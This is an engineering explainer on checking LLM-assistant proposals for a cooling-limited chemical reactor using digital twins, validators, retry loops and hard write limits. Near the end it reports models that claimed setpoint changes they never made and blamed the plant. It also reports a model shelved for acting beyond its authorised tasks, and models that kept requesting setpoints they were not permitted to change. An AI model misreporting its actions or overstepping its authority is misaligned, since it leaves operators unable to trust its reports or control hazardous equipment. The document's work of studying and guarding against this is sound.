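A twin with the right $UA$ can still start from the wrong state. Suppose that 90% of the example reactor's feed normally reacts, so that complete reaction would release 600 kJ per kilogram of feed. Each extra percentage point of unreacted feed in the 10-tonne vessel then stores 60 MJ, enough to warm the contents by 1.5 K. If the software estimates 10% unreacted feed and the vessel holds 15%, the forecast omits up to 7.5 K of possible warming, out of a margin of 10 K. A faulty sensor can cause a similar error.

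Unreacted material can build up when a reactor runs too cold. *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a reactor at a British dye factory that exploded in 1996 after many years without a problem. The batch first overheated to almost 50 °C, above the normal 30 to 40 °C, and then became too cold. Investigators believe that about 30% unreacted nitrosyl sulfuric acid, the ingredient operators were feeding in, accumulated during the cold period (AIChE, 2018). A temperature limit alone would miss this danger, since a cold reactor looks safer than a warm one.

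Laboratory studies and computer simulations suggested that the accumulated acid might not have been enough to cause that runaway. A simulation includes only the reactions that someone wrote into it. AIChE explains that decomposition reactions that hardly matter at the intended temperature can become significant at high temperature, releasing more heat and producing gas that raises the pressure. A digital twin that models only the intended reaction would therefore forecast too low a temperature in these conditions, where the forecast matters most.

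A digital twin can also miss mechanical details. At Synthron, operators closed the reactor's access hatch with four of the 18 clamps that the manufacturer specified. The Chemical Safety Board calculated that the hatch began to leak flammable vapour at about 23 psi, although the vessel was rated for 75 psi. A model built from the design documents would have shown the vessel still sealed at that pressure. A twin of the example reactor could similarly miss a partly blocked coolant pipe. If the blockage kept the jacket from getting colder than 305 K, even a clean heat-transfer surface could remove only 1,750 kW, too little for the proposal.

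Operating data also provide little information about how a reactor behaves outside its normal range. The control loop keeps the temperature near 340 K, so the records barely show how much faster the reaction runs at 345 K or 350 K. Two estimates of this temperature sensitivity can fit a year of readings equally well but give very different forecasts once the cooling runs out. Engineers can determine the sensitivity by measuring heat release at several temperatures in the laboratory, but Synthron had never run such tests.

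A digital twin can simulate a fault only after the fault has been identified. If nobody has noticed fouling, for example, the rollout simulates a clean reactor. In the reactor tests by Vyas and colleagues, the monitoring software identified the fault, and each rollout included it. They assume that this diagnosis is available, and they acknowledge that the twin can check actions only against fault conditions that someone has modelled in advance.

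### Checking a proposal against a range of values

Engineers rarely know $UA$ exactly, but from past cleaning cycles they may know that it stays between 40 and 50 kW/K. They can then require a proposal to work for every value in that range. At 10 t/h the reactor releases 1,500 kW, or 150 kW for each tonne per hour of feed $F$, so the condition is

$$150\,F \;\le\; \min_{40 \le UA \le 50} UA \times (340-300) = 1{,}600\ \text{kW}$$

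The highest permissible feed is 10.67 t/h, a rise of about 7% instead of 20%. A real plant would run below this limit, because at 1,600 kW in the worst case the valve is fully open and the loop has no capacity left to correct a disturbance.

Allowing for the whole range reduces production. A clean reactor could take 33% more feed, and the fouled one 12% more. Better measurements recover some of the lost production. If a recent test put $UA$ between 41 and 43 kW/K, the limit would rise to 1,640 kW, which allows 9% more feed.

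The check protects the plant only if the true value lies within the range. A loss of a quarter, like the one at Synthron, would reduce $UA$ to 37.5 kW/K. The jacket could then remove at most 1,500 kW, which is the present load, so even the 7% increase would be unsafe.

Checking a proposal against one uncertain parameter takes only one extra rollout, with the parameter at the bad end of its range. Ten parameters, each set either high or low, give 1,024 combinations, and in a nonlinear process the worst case may lie between the extremes. Engineers therefore usually sample combinations at random, which can miss the worst one. Vyas and colleagues write in *From Detection to Action* that their method would need this kind of robust limit, along with interval bounds and continuous recalibration, on a plant that differs from its twin, but they did not test any of these.

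### Verification, validation and uncertainty

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine give the fullest official guidance on trusting a digital twin. *The Digital Twin Landscape*, a chapter of their 2024 report, defines three tasks using definitions from an earlier study of computer models.

Verification establishes whether the program solves its equations correctly. For the reactor twin, an engineer might halve the time step and check that the forecast stays the same. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. An engineer might raise the feed by 5% and compare the recorded valve movement with the forecast. Uncertainty quantification expresses the remaining uncertainty in numbers, such as a $UA$ between 40 and 50 kW/K, and uses them to calculate a range of forecast temperatures.

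Because a twin is validated "for its intended use", one that engineers validated for planning maintenance at 10 t/h is not validated for approving a move to 12 t/h. The National Academies also stress that validation can expire. A twin may need a fresh check when equipment wears, sensors change, engineers update the model, or people start using the twin for new decisions. Over its life, a plant can also reach states far from those engineers considered when they first verified the twin.

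The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) lists continual validation and the treatment of conditions outside the tested range as open research problems. It also notes a lack of standards for reporting how well engineers have validated a model. Many people who briefed the report's committee felt that publicity about digital twins outweighed the evidence of success.

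Most methods for continually validating digital twins come from manufacturing, and *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) surveys several. Overbeck and colleagues compared the daily output of a car-parts line with its twin's prediction. Lugaresi and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two time series to align them as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance between them. This method tolerates a twin that runs slightly early or late.

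Such methods detect fouling only if they compare the right quantity. In the example, the temperature would match perfectly for months while the gap in jacket temperature grew to nearly 6 K.

### Errors measured on real equipment

Published tests give some idea of how large twin errors are. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) compared a twin with a year of readings from the cooling plant of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using 47,186 records taken ten minutes apart. The typical error in return temperature was at most 2.67%, within the study's 5% target, which was based on a guideline from ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers.

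The twin's predicted temperatures were also consistently 0.5 to 0.9 °C too high, which the researchers attribute to a heat capacity about 6% below the one in the dataset. They chose the lower value so that the test would not be circular. In one loop the coolant warmed by only 13.8 °C, so an error of 0.8 °C corresponds to about 6% of the heat removed. The researchers had also filtered out sensor anomalies and maintenance shutdowns, which probably excluded some of the conditions in which a twin is least accurate.

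A proposal changes a setting, so the twin's response to a change matters more than its agreement with steady readings. *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins* (2026) tests this response on an air-conditioning system that uses a drying agent to supply very dry air. The model settled within 0.6 °C of three measured temperatures. When the operators raised a heater setpoint by 2 °C, the supply air warmed by 2.0 °C, but the model had predicted 2.19 °C, nearly 10% too much. The predicted heater power was 4.8% higher than the measured value, which the researchers had not used to fit the model.

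A twin's errors also depend on how far ahead it predicts. In *Digital twin with automatic disturbance detection for an expert-controlled SAG mill* (2025), a model of an ore-grinding mill predicted motor power to within 5% and bearing pressure to within 1%, with 99% certainty, but only 2.5 minutes ahead. The model learned from data instead of solving physical equations, and the researchers derived a threshold for retraining it.

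None of this equipment was an exothermic reactor, so the figures are only a rough guide. But the example proposal passed on the clean twin with a margin of 200 kW out of 2,000 kW, and a 10% error in cooling capacity would eliminate that margin.

### Why a search for profit finds the twin's errors

An average error of a few per cent understates the risk when software uses the twin to choose among many settings. Suppose 20 settings are equally profitable, and the twin's profit estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The setting with the highest estimate will look $1.87\sigma$ better than it is, on average. With 100 settings, the figure is about $2.5\sigma$. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Neighbouring settings usually share some of their error, which weakens the effect, but a wider search still tends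 to select settings whose profit the twin overestimates.

Errors in a digital twin matter more when an assistant searches for the most profitable setting, because that setting often lies right at a safety limit. If the operator asked for the highest feed the cooling can support, a twin that assumes a clean jacket would return 13.3 t/h, which needs 2,000 kW of cooling from a jacket that can remove only 1,680 kW. If the twin's $UA$ had been too low instead, the plant would only have lost some production. An assistant that submits proposals until one passes is also searching, even if nobody programmed it to maximise profit.

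For decades, refineries have used real-time optimisation (RTO) software, which fits a model to recent readings, finds the most profitable setpoints, and repeats every hour or so. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016) examines commercial systems on crude-oil distillation units at two Brazilian refineries. One system used a model of about 100,000 equations, and the researchers followed it through 1,000 runs over three months.

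The fitting step reached a solution in only 59.7% of the runs. It was meant to use readings from steady operation, but users could set their own tolerance for what counted as steady. For eight signals over 23 days, the software's test classified the plant as steady almost all the time, while the standard version of the same statistical test almost never did. The fitted values that described the crude oil often jumped by as much as 20% between fits about an hour and a half apart, although the oil changed only about once a week. The researchers suggest that these values were compensating for errors in the rest of the model.

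At each successful run the software predicted a higher profit, as an optimiser always will, but the median predicted gain was only 0.01%. The profit calculated at the start of the next run was usually lower than predicted. Both profit figures come from the same imperfect model, so the exact shortfall is uncertain. Still, this is the most direct evidence here, from a working plant, that the gains predicted by optimising on a model may not occur.

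Repeatedly refitting a digital twin's parameters to plant data may still not lead to the plant's true best setting. According to *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020), it is sure to do so only if some choice of parameters gives the model the same best setting as the plant. There may be no such choice if the model's equations leave out a side reaction.

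Modifier adaptation, an alternative, keeps the parameters unchanged and adds the measured gap between plant and model to the next prediction. In the example, the twin predicts a jacket temperature of 310.0 K for the present feed and the sensor reads 304.3 K, a gap of 5.7 K. After correction, the twin predicts 301.3 K for a feed of 11 t/h, which the jacket can reach, and 299.8 K for 11.5 t/h, which it cannot. The correction therefore stops the increase at the right step, even though nobody has identified the fouling.

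The full method also corrects the slope, or how strongly the plant responds to each setting. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) identifies estimating these slopes as the difficult part. Engineers have to change settings on the real plant to measure them, and the refinery study found such methods virtually absent from industry because the experiments take so much time. Making a proposed change in steps provides some of this information without separate experiments. The first 5% increase cools the twin's jacket by 1.5 K and the real one by 1.8 K, and software can compare the two figures before anyone approves the second step.

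## Checking a proposal and asking again after a rejection

When the validator rejects a proposal after a rollout on the digital twin, the software usually prompts the language model for another. Retries can correct a careless mistake, but each one is also another chance for an unsafe proposal to pass.

### The loop and its notation

In the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues, the language model draws a proposal $\hat a_t$ given the prompt $p_t$, and the validator returns a verdict $z_t$. The software builds the prompt as

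$$p_t = \Phi\big(x_t,\, f_t,\, R(\mathcal{K}, x_t, f_t),\, h_t\big)$$

The function $\Phi$ builds the prompt from the plant's state $x_t$, a description $f_t$ of any fault that monitoring software has detected, passages $R$ retrieved from the plant knowledge $\mathcal{K}$, and a record $h_t$ of earlier rejections. The proposal must come from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions that the engineers allow. After each rejection, the software adds the reason to $h_t$ and builds a new prompt, up to a fixed number of attempts.

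Suppose the operator of the example reactor asks for the highest feed the cooling can support, and the model proposes 14 t/h. That feed releases 2,100 kW of heat, but the twin assumes a clean jacket that can remove 2,000 kW. The temperature therefore climbs in the rollout, and the validator rejects the proposal. The entry added to $h_t$ gives the reason, which is that the cooling is 100 kW short with the coolant valve fully open. The model then proposes 13 t/h, which needs 1,950 kW of cooling, and the validator accepts it.

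### Rule-based checks and rollouts

A rule-based check, which the tutorial calls symbolic validation, compares the proposal with a written description of the plant. It can confirm that a valve exists, that a value is in range, or that the plant may move from its present operating mode to the proposed one. It takes almost no time and always gives the same answer for the same proposal, but it does not model the plant's physics. A rollout simulates the physics, but it takes longer and covers only what the twin represents. The table shows both checks applied to the example reactor, under a rule that the feed may change by at most 5% at a time.

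| Proposal | Rule-based check | Rollout on a twin that assumes a clean jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Open a valve whose tag does not exist | Rejects | Has nothing to simulate |
| Set the feed to 15 in one move, after confusing cubic metres with tonnes | Rejects, because the move is 50% | Rejects if it reads 15 as tonnes, accepts if it reads cubic metres |
| Raise the feed to 14 t/h in small steps | Accepts | Rejects, because the cooling runs out |
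| Raise the feed to 12 t/h in small steps with a fouled jacket | Accepts | Accepts |
| Raise the feed during repairs to the spare coolant pump | Rejects only if a rule consults the maintenance records | Accepts |

Neither method catches the fouled jacket, since no rule mentions it and the twin has the wrong value.

The right check depends largely on the type of problem the plant has. In a batch plant that moves between a few modes, such as filling one tank and then emptying it, the likely mistakes are a wrong route or a wrong pump, and rules catch those. When the assistant adjusts setpoints, most mistakes concern dynamics, and catching them requires a rollout. Many faults require both checks, for example when the plant switches to a spare pump and then needs new setpoints. Vyas and colleagues recommend checking these in stages and keeping track of the stage, because the model may otherwise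 respond to a rejected setpoint by abandoning the pump.

Engineers also have to write acceptance criteria for a rollout. The tutorial suggests limiting the time spent in unsafe conditions and the time taken to reach a safe state, and requiring that the recovery lasts and the actuators don't reach their limits. Even with a good simulation, poor criteria can let an unsafe proposal pass. In the two-heater experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz judged temperature only by the average of the two heaters, so a proposal could pass while one heater overheated and the other stayed cold.

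### How often a retry succeeds

The same 2025 paper tests the loop on an abstract problem in which the validator cannot make a mistake. A finite state machine is a list of operating modes and the moves allowed between them. Vyas and Mercangöz generated random machines with 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 transitions, and asked a model for a route from a faulty state to normal operation. Software checked each route and reported any move that the machine did not allow, and the model could then try up to five more times. They used 20 machines of each of ten sizes, or 200 in total, although the abstract gives the total as 180.

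GPT-4o found a valid route on the first try for 80 to 100% of the machines, depending on their size, and for all of them within five retries. GPT-4o mini did almost as well. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, found a valid route for only 30% of the largest machines, even after all its retries. A textbook search algorithm would solve all these puzzles almost instantly, so the experiment is useful as a test of the check-and-retry loop but gives no reason to use a language model to find routes.

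Llama's results show that retries can help very little. On the machines with 25 states, it solved 5 of 20 on the first attempt, and retries added one more. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 25% chance of success, Llama would have solved about 82% of the machines within six attempts. On most retries, it instead returned a route that it had just been instructed in the prompt to avoid.

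Vyas and colleagues ran the loop on simulated equipment in *From Detection to Action*. Their mixing module has three tanks that empty in turn into a fourth, through a main pump or a bypass pump. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. The results list only 50 runs, ten for each of five faults. The other ten are probably the fault-free trials that the researchers ran beforehand, which would make the totals match, but this is not stated in the paper. In that case, the scores on faults alone would be 50 of 50 and 41 of 50.

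All nine failures came from two of the faults. When the main pump had degraded, GPT-4o-mini switched on the correct equipment every time but often switched on the main pump as well, and 71 of its 184 activations were unwarranted. Nine of the ten runs with this fault needed a correction, and retries succeeded in four of those nine. When a sensor had failed but the normal route still worked, the model tended to choose the bypass anyway. Six runs with this fault needed a correction, and retries succeeded in two.

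The second test used the stirred-tank reactor that resembles the running example. The model had to propose new setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow, and could retry up to five times.

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Weakened outlet pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Coolant valve stuck almost closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
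| All faults | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

With the stuck valve, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries on average and always reached a workable answer. GPT-4o-mini succeeded only on the first attempt, and all six of its retried runs failed. Vyas and colleagues conclude that retries fix passing errors but do not help when a model cannot identify which part of the plant is at fault.

With ten runs per fault, a difference such as 8 against 9 could easily be due to chance. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of several per cent, because a system that fails 6% of the time would still succeed 50 times in a row about once in 22 tries. Both models are also small and old by 2026 standards, so a current model would probably need fewer retries. A more basic limitation is that the simulation that checked each proposal also stood in for the plant. The experiment therefore measures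 how often a model finds an acceptable proposal, but not how often a validator accepts a bad one.

The format of the plant description also affects how many retries a model needs. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, tested models on a clogged pipe in a simulated mixing module, where the remedy was to increase pump power. They described the module in plain text, simulation code, or engineering diagrams. With plain text, GPT-4o got all 15 expected actions right after one retry. With the code, it got 12 right after six retries, missed the pump action three times, and used five times as many tokens. The study covers a single fault and reports one set of results for each combination of model and format.

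### What to say to the model after a rejection

Vyas and colleagues advise in the tutorial that a rejection should name the limit that the proposal broke, by how much, and on which actuator. They expect this to lead to a good answer much faster than a bare "no", but they offer no measurements, and the best evidence is mixed. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 four kinds of puzzle whose answers software can check exactly. In a block-stacking puzzle, the model solved 60% when told only that its answer was wrong and 87% when also told the first error. In an arithmetic puzzle and a graph-colouring puzzle, the extra detail made almost no difference. On three of the four puzzles, asking the same question up to 25 times without feedback worked at least as well as giving feedback.

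When the validator is wrong, detailed feedback can also steer proposals toward settings that pass the check but are unsafe in the plant. In the example above, the message "100 kW short" led the model to lower its proposal from 14 t/h to 13 t/h, just under the twin's limit of 13.3 t/h. But the real jacket is fouled and can remove only 1,680 kW, enough for 11.2 t/h, so the twin accepts unsafe rates between 11.2 and 13.3 t/h.

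### When the attempts run out

After the last failed attempt, the system needs a sensible fallback. In the stirred-tank study a fixed policy took over, and Vyas and colleagues counted those runs as failures even though the plant might have kept running. Other prototypes are less careful. In the state-machine experiment the software kept the last route even if it was invalid, and in the heater experiment it applied the best proposal so far. Gill and colleagues describe a safety system that would shut the plant down or call a person, but their published algorithm passes the last rejected action to the simulated plant, in a step labelled "fallback". This does no harm in a simulation, but on real equipment the same code would let rejected actions through in the hardest cases.

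The right fallback depends on the reason for the request. If the operator only wanted more throughput, the software can leave the feed at 10 t/h. If fouling has already pushed the coolant valve fully open and the temperature is rising, doing nothing is dangerous, and the fallback should cut the feed by an amount engineers have worked out beforehand. The software also needs a deadline for switching to the fallback. If the reactor will reach 350 K in 15 minutes and a feed cut takes five minutes to work, the software can keep asking for new proposals for at most ten minutes, even if it has attempts left.

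### How retries add to the risk

Suppose a validator passes 95% of safe proposals and 2% of unsafe ones. Let $s$ be the share of the model's proposals that are safe, $\beta = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.02$. The chance that the validator accepts a given proposal is $q = s\beta + (1-s)\alpha$. The software executes an unsafe proposal on attempt $j$ if it rejected the first $j-1$ and then wrongly accepted this one, which has probability $(1-q)^{j-1}(1-s)\alpha$. Adding this up over $n$ attempts gives

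$$P_n = (1-s)\,\alpha\;\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{q}$$

| Proposals that are safe | Unsafe one executed, one attempt | Unsafe one executed, up to five attempts | Safe one executed, up to five attempts | Fallback after five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 20.8% | 70.9% |

Retries are worthwhile for the model that is usually right. They raise the chance of a safe change from 66.5% to 98.7% and add 0.3 percentage points to the risk of an unsafe one. For the model that is usually wrong, with the same validator and the same five attempts, an unsafe proposal is executed about one time in twelve.

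The share of accepted proposals that are safe depends on the share that were safe before the check. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that passing one check multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct (here, safe) by $\beta/\alpha$, which is 47.5 in this case. If 70% of proposals are safe, the odds rise from 7:3 to about 111:1. If only 5% are safe, they rise from 1:19 to only 2.5:1, so 29% of accepted proposals are unsafe. By a formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), the unsafe share also approaches 29% if the software keeps asking until a proposal passes. A validator's error rates therefore mean little without the share of proposals that are safe, which is likely to be lowest in rare faults.

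The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that each new proposal has the same chance of being safe and the validator's mistakes are unrelated to one another. Real attempts break both assumptions. Feedback can raise the share of safe proposals on later attempts, which would make the figures too pessimistic. Llama's repeated routes suggest the figures could instead be too optimistic, because a rejection can be a sign that the request is hard for the model.

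That second effect can be large. Suppose the model's proposals are safe 70% of the time for nine requests out of ten, and 5% of the time for the remaining hard requests. A proposal that the validator accepts on the first attempt is unsafe 1.2% of the time. After three rejections, the request has a 72% chance of being a hard one, and a proposal accepted on the fourth attempt is unsafe 6.5% of the time. A proposal that passed after several rejections therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passed immediately, and the operator should see the number of attempts. The tutorial's advice to stop when the same kind of failure repeats, rather than after a fixed number of attempts, fits this reasoning.

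Correlated validator errors are worse still. A digital twin with the wrong $UA$ wrongly passes every feed rate between 11.2 and 13.3 t/h, every time, rather than a random 2% of unsafe proposals. The 2% would be an average over many situations, and on a day when the jacket is fouled, the true rate for requests like this one is close to 100%.

### Why another language model is a weak judge

A second language model could check each proposal against procedures and maintenance notes that no rule covers, but this may not improve the results. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own answers, it solved fewer problems on three of four kinds of puzzle than it did with a single unchecked answer. On the fourth, block-stacking, self-checking raised the share solved from 40% to 55%, but an exact checker did better there too.

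On block-stacking, GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that a plan was correct by about 4.6, a tenth of the 47.5 in the example. On graph colouring, it accepted 4% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones, so its approval lowered the odds that an answer was correct. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones check such puzzles far better. The harder problem is that the judge and the proposer tend to make the same mistakes, and better models may not fix that.

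*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a language-model judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, and so overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The two-heater experiment was open to this problem because the instructions for its temperature check told a language model to forecast the temperatures itself. The published forecasts for that same task left out most of the heat losses.

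Repeating the same kind of check removes fewer errors than it would if the checks were independent. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models several checks that must all accept an answer. In his example, half the answers are wrong at the start, and each check catches 70% of the errors. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, 4.7% would be, about 20 times as many. The errors that pass the early checks are the ones this kind of checker tends to miss. If it misses some errors every time, adding more checks won't remove them. These results come from a model and synthetic data, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) makes the same point about real judges, that a judge fooled once by an answer tends to be fooled by it again.

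Han recommends making the checks less alike by using a different model family or source of evidence. Changing the provider may not be enough, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Rules, physics simulations and fresh sensor readings fail for different reasons than language models do. For the example reactor, one measurement of the jacket temperature would be a better check than a panel of model reviewers.

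A language model can be useful as an extra reviewer that may reject a proposal but never approve one alone. For example, it might find a shift-log note that someone has postponed cleaning the jacket. But every mistaken rejection triggers another attempt, and a reviewer that rejects good proposals at a higher rate than bad ones would leave the other checks with a larger share of bad proposals.

### Why an approval expires

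A validator's acceptance applies to the plant state from which the rollout started. That state keeps changing while the model writes, the twin runs and the operator reads. On the physical heater rig, the readings had changed by the second attempt.

Slow changes can also invalidate a check on the reactor. Suppose engineers have corrected the twin to the true $UA$ of 42 kW/K, and in the morning the validator accepts a feed of 11 t/h, which needs 1,650 kW of cooling when the jacket can remove 1,680 kW. By the afternoon the cooling water has warmed, raising the jacket's minimum temperature from 300 K to 302 K and reducing the heat it can remove to 1,596 kW. If the operator accepts the proposal then, the reactor will be 54 kW short of cooling, even though the check was correct when the software ran it.

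Engineers can attach conditions to each approval, such as a time limit and a permitted range for the coolant temperature, and have the software repeat the check just before it writes the setpoint. A plan with several steps needs a new check before each step, because a single approval for all four steps of the feed increase would be most out of date at the last step, which is the riskiest.

The tutorial recommends runtime monitoring after the change, to compare the live readings with the forecast that justified accepting it. If the readings diverge from the forecast, the software can cancel the remaining steps. The comparison has to include the coolant valve or the jacket temperature, because fouling does not show in the reactor temperature until no cooling capacity is left.

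## Limits on what the assistant can change

If a validator's digital twin has the wrong cooling figure, the validator accepts the same unsafe feed rates every time. The plant therefore also needs limits that hold regardless of what the model proposes or the twin forecasts. How much those limits must prevent depends on how much authority the plant gives the assistant.

### Five levels of authority

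Suppose the assistant again confuses cubic metres with tonnes and proposes a feed of 15 t/h instead of 12, and the validator misses the mistake. The table shows how this proposal can affect the example reactor at five levels of assistant authority.

| Level | What the assistant can do | What the bad proposal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read plant data and answer questions | Nothing directly, since the assistant makes no proposals, but the same unit mistake in an answer can mislead the operator |
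| Advise | Suggest a change, which the operator enters by hand | The operator may type in 15 |
| Write after approval | Prepare a command, which software carries out once the operator approves | One click sets the feed to 15 |
| Write within narrow bounds | Change certain setpoints by limited amounts without approval | A write limit blocks 15, and with a 5% step limit the worst the assistant can do in one move is 10.5 |
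| Write freely | Change any setpoint by any amount | The feed goes to 15 at once |

At 15 t/h the reactor releases 2,250 kW, and even at 350 K the fouled jacket can remove only 2,100 kW. The temperature therefore rises to 350 K, where the safety instrumented system has to cut off the feed. At 10.5 t/h the reactor releases 1,575 kW, and the temperature loop can keep the temperature under control.

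Advising and writing after approval differ only in who enters the number. An operator who types 15 into a field that shows 10 has one more chance to notice the jump. An approval button removes that chance, but it also removes typing errors. The software then has to carry out exactly the command the operator saw. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes one such arrangement for an electricity grid control room. Every model output is either a tool request or a final answer, and a separate approval step executes the model's earlier request. If the software instead had the model write the command again after approval, the model might write a different one.

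Few people who work on these systems defend letting the assistant write settings freely. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (2026) calls direct deployment in safety-critical environments "unacceptable", because the models give varying answers, invent facts and don't understand physics. The practical choice is usually among the other four levels, and a plant can choose a different one for each setpoint. For example, the assistant might adjust the reactor's feed within narrow bounds, only advise on its temperature, and only read the safety system's trip limits.

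### Limits outside the model

The easiest way to limit what an assistant can change is to write a rule such as "never raise the feed by more than 5% at a time" in its prompt. But a prompt only makes some outputs more likely than others. GPT-3.5 broke a two-line heating rule on 40% of its first attempts. Newer models follow instructions far better, but stronger models can still overstep. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in those tests the model tended to act beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back.

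A limit in ordinary software compares two numbers and always gives the same result for the same input. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested this kind of limit on a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that dries and conditions air for a test chamber. Every command from the language model had to go through one piece of code, which they call a safety layer. The code checked, in order, whether the setpoint was on the list for that run, whether the value was in the permitted range, and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then checked the size of the step, the total change in the past hour, the cumulative change and the time since the last change. If the command passed every check, the code wrote the value to the controller, read it back and logged the result.

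For the example reactor, the limits might look like this.

| Limit | Setting | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tags | The feed setpoint only | Switching the temperature controller to manual, or changing its gains |
| Value range | 8 to 13 t/h | A feed of 15 t/h |
| Step size | 5% of the present feed | A jump from 8 to 13 t/h |
| Waiting time | One hour between changes | A new change before the last one has taken effect |
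| Cumulative cap | 10% above or below the feed that the operator last set | A slow climb to 13 t/h |
| Time-out | Return to the operator's feed if the assistant stops responding for 30 minutes | An unattended experiment |

The upper end of the range is 13 t/h because a clean jacket can support that feed. A fixed range has to allow settings that are safe only in good conditions, so it can't keep the plant safe on its own.

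Joo and Kim ran 14 live trials. In eight, the model had to raise the humidity of the air leaving the chamber, and in the other six it had to raise the chamber's temperature by 0.6 °C. It could change only one setpoint per trial and had to discover which one from the commands the layer blocked. The humidity or temperature reached its target band in 12 trials. The layer blocked 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of the blocked commands named a setpoint not on the list, nine exceeded the cumulative cap and one exceeded the step limit.

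The share of blocked commands would probably have been lower if the prompt had stated the limits. Still, the commands were reasonable ideas. Eleven of the 15 off-list commands tried to change the chilled-water setpoint, which should be adjusted together with the supply-air temperature, according to the plant's documentation. A capable model that knows the plant well will find setpoints that could help with its task, including those that engineers never meant it to change.

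In at least four of the 14 runs, the models also reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one run, the model issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the controller. Twice it found the setpoint unchanged and attributed this to the plant. An operator therefore has to take the history of changes from the write layer's log. Vyas and colleagues recommend that such a log also include the information the model retrieved, the validator's verdict and the outcome, and they consider the log non-negotiable for industrial use.

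Limits on individual setpoints can still allow a bad combination of changes. Suppose the engineers add the temperature setpoint to the list, with a permitted change of 2 K. On the fouled reactor, a feed of 11 t/h at 340 K needs 1,650 kW of cooling, and the jacket can remove 1,680 kW. Lowering the temperature to 338 K at the normal feed is also feasible, because the reactor then needs at most 1,500 kW and the jacket can remove 1,596 kW. Making both changes can require up to 1,650 kW of cooling, but the jacket can remove only 1,596 kW. The coolant valve then opens fully, and the loop can no longer correct a disturbance. Engineers can avoid this by letting the assistant change only one setpoint at a time, as Joo and Kim did, or by adding a limit on the coolant valve itself.

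### How small permitted steps add up

A limit on the size of each change, used alone, allows any total change given enough time. If the assistant may raise the feed by 5% of its present value every hour, the increases compound.

| Hour | Feed (t/h) | Heat to remove (kW) | Jacket needed on the fouled reactor (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1,500 | 304.3 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 1,575 | 302.5 |
| 2 | 11.03 | 1,654 | 300.6 |
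| 3 | 11.58 | 1,736 | 298.7 |
| 4 | 12.16 | 1,823 | 296.6 |
| 5 | 12.76 | 1,914 | 294.4 |

The fouled reactor runs out of cooling at the third step, when it needs a jacket colder than 300 K, even though every step meets the 5% limit, the one-hour wait and the 8 to 13 t/h range. A 10% cap on the total change stops the increase at 11 t/h, which the reactor can just sustain.

The cap works only if its starting point stays fixed. If the software measured the 10% from the feed at the start of each shift, the assistant could reach 11 t/h in one shift and 12.1 t/h in the next. Measuring from the last feed that a person chose avoids this, but it means asking a person now and then.

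This kind of creep is more likely in slow plants, because a change has hardly begun to take effect by the model's next prompt. The chamber in Joo and Kim's plant has a time constant of about three hours, the time it takes to complete 63% of its response. Their software prompted the model every ten minutes, by which time only about 5% of the response to a change would have been visible. A model given readings that show almost no effect may well request a further change. In the first of the temperature runs, the cumulative cap stopped further changes. In another, the model kept requesting them until the software ended the run after five refusals in a row.

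Simulating proposed settings on a digital twin does not reliably catch slow drift. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) put a language model in charge of the purity targets of a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture into a light and a heavy product. Every five minutes the model proposed new targets, and a copy of the simulation ran each proposal forward for 30 minutes and checked nine limits. The heavy product was meant to contain 1% of the light component, and the limit was 3%.

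After a sudden 20% rise in feed, the heavy product drifted off specification. In six of ten runs without the check, the model began proposing the drifted purity as the new target, and then a slightly worse one. Without the check, the light component in the heavy product could reach 69%. With the check, the early proposals all passed because each led to a stable and acceptable result over the next 30 minutes. The check intervened only when the drift approached the 3% limit. It kept the column close to that limit, a large improvement, but did not return it to specification.

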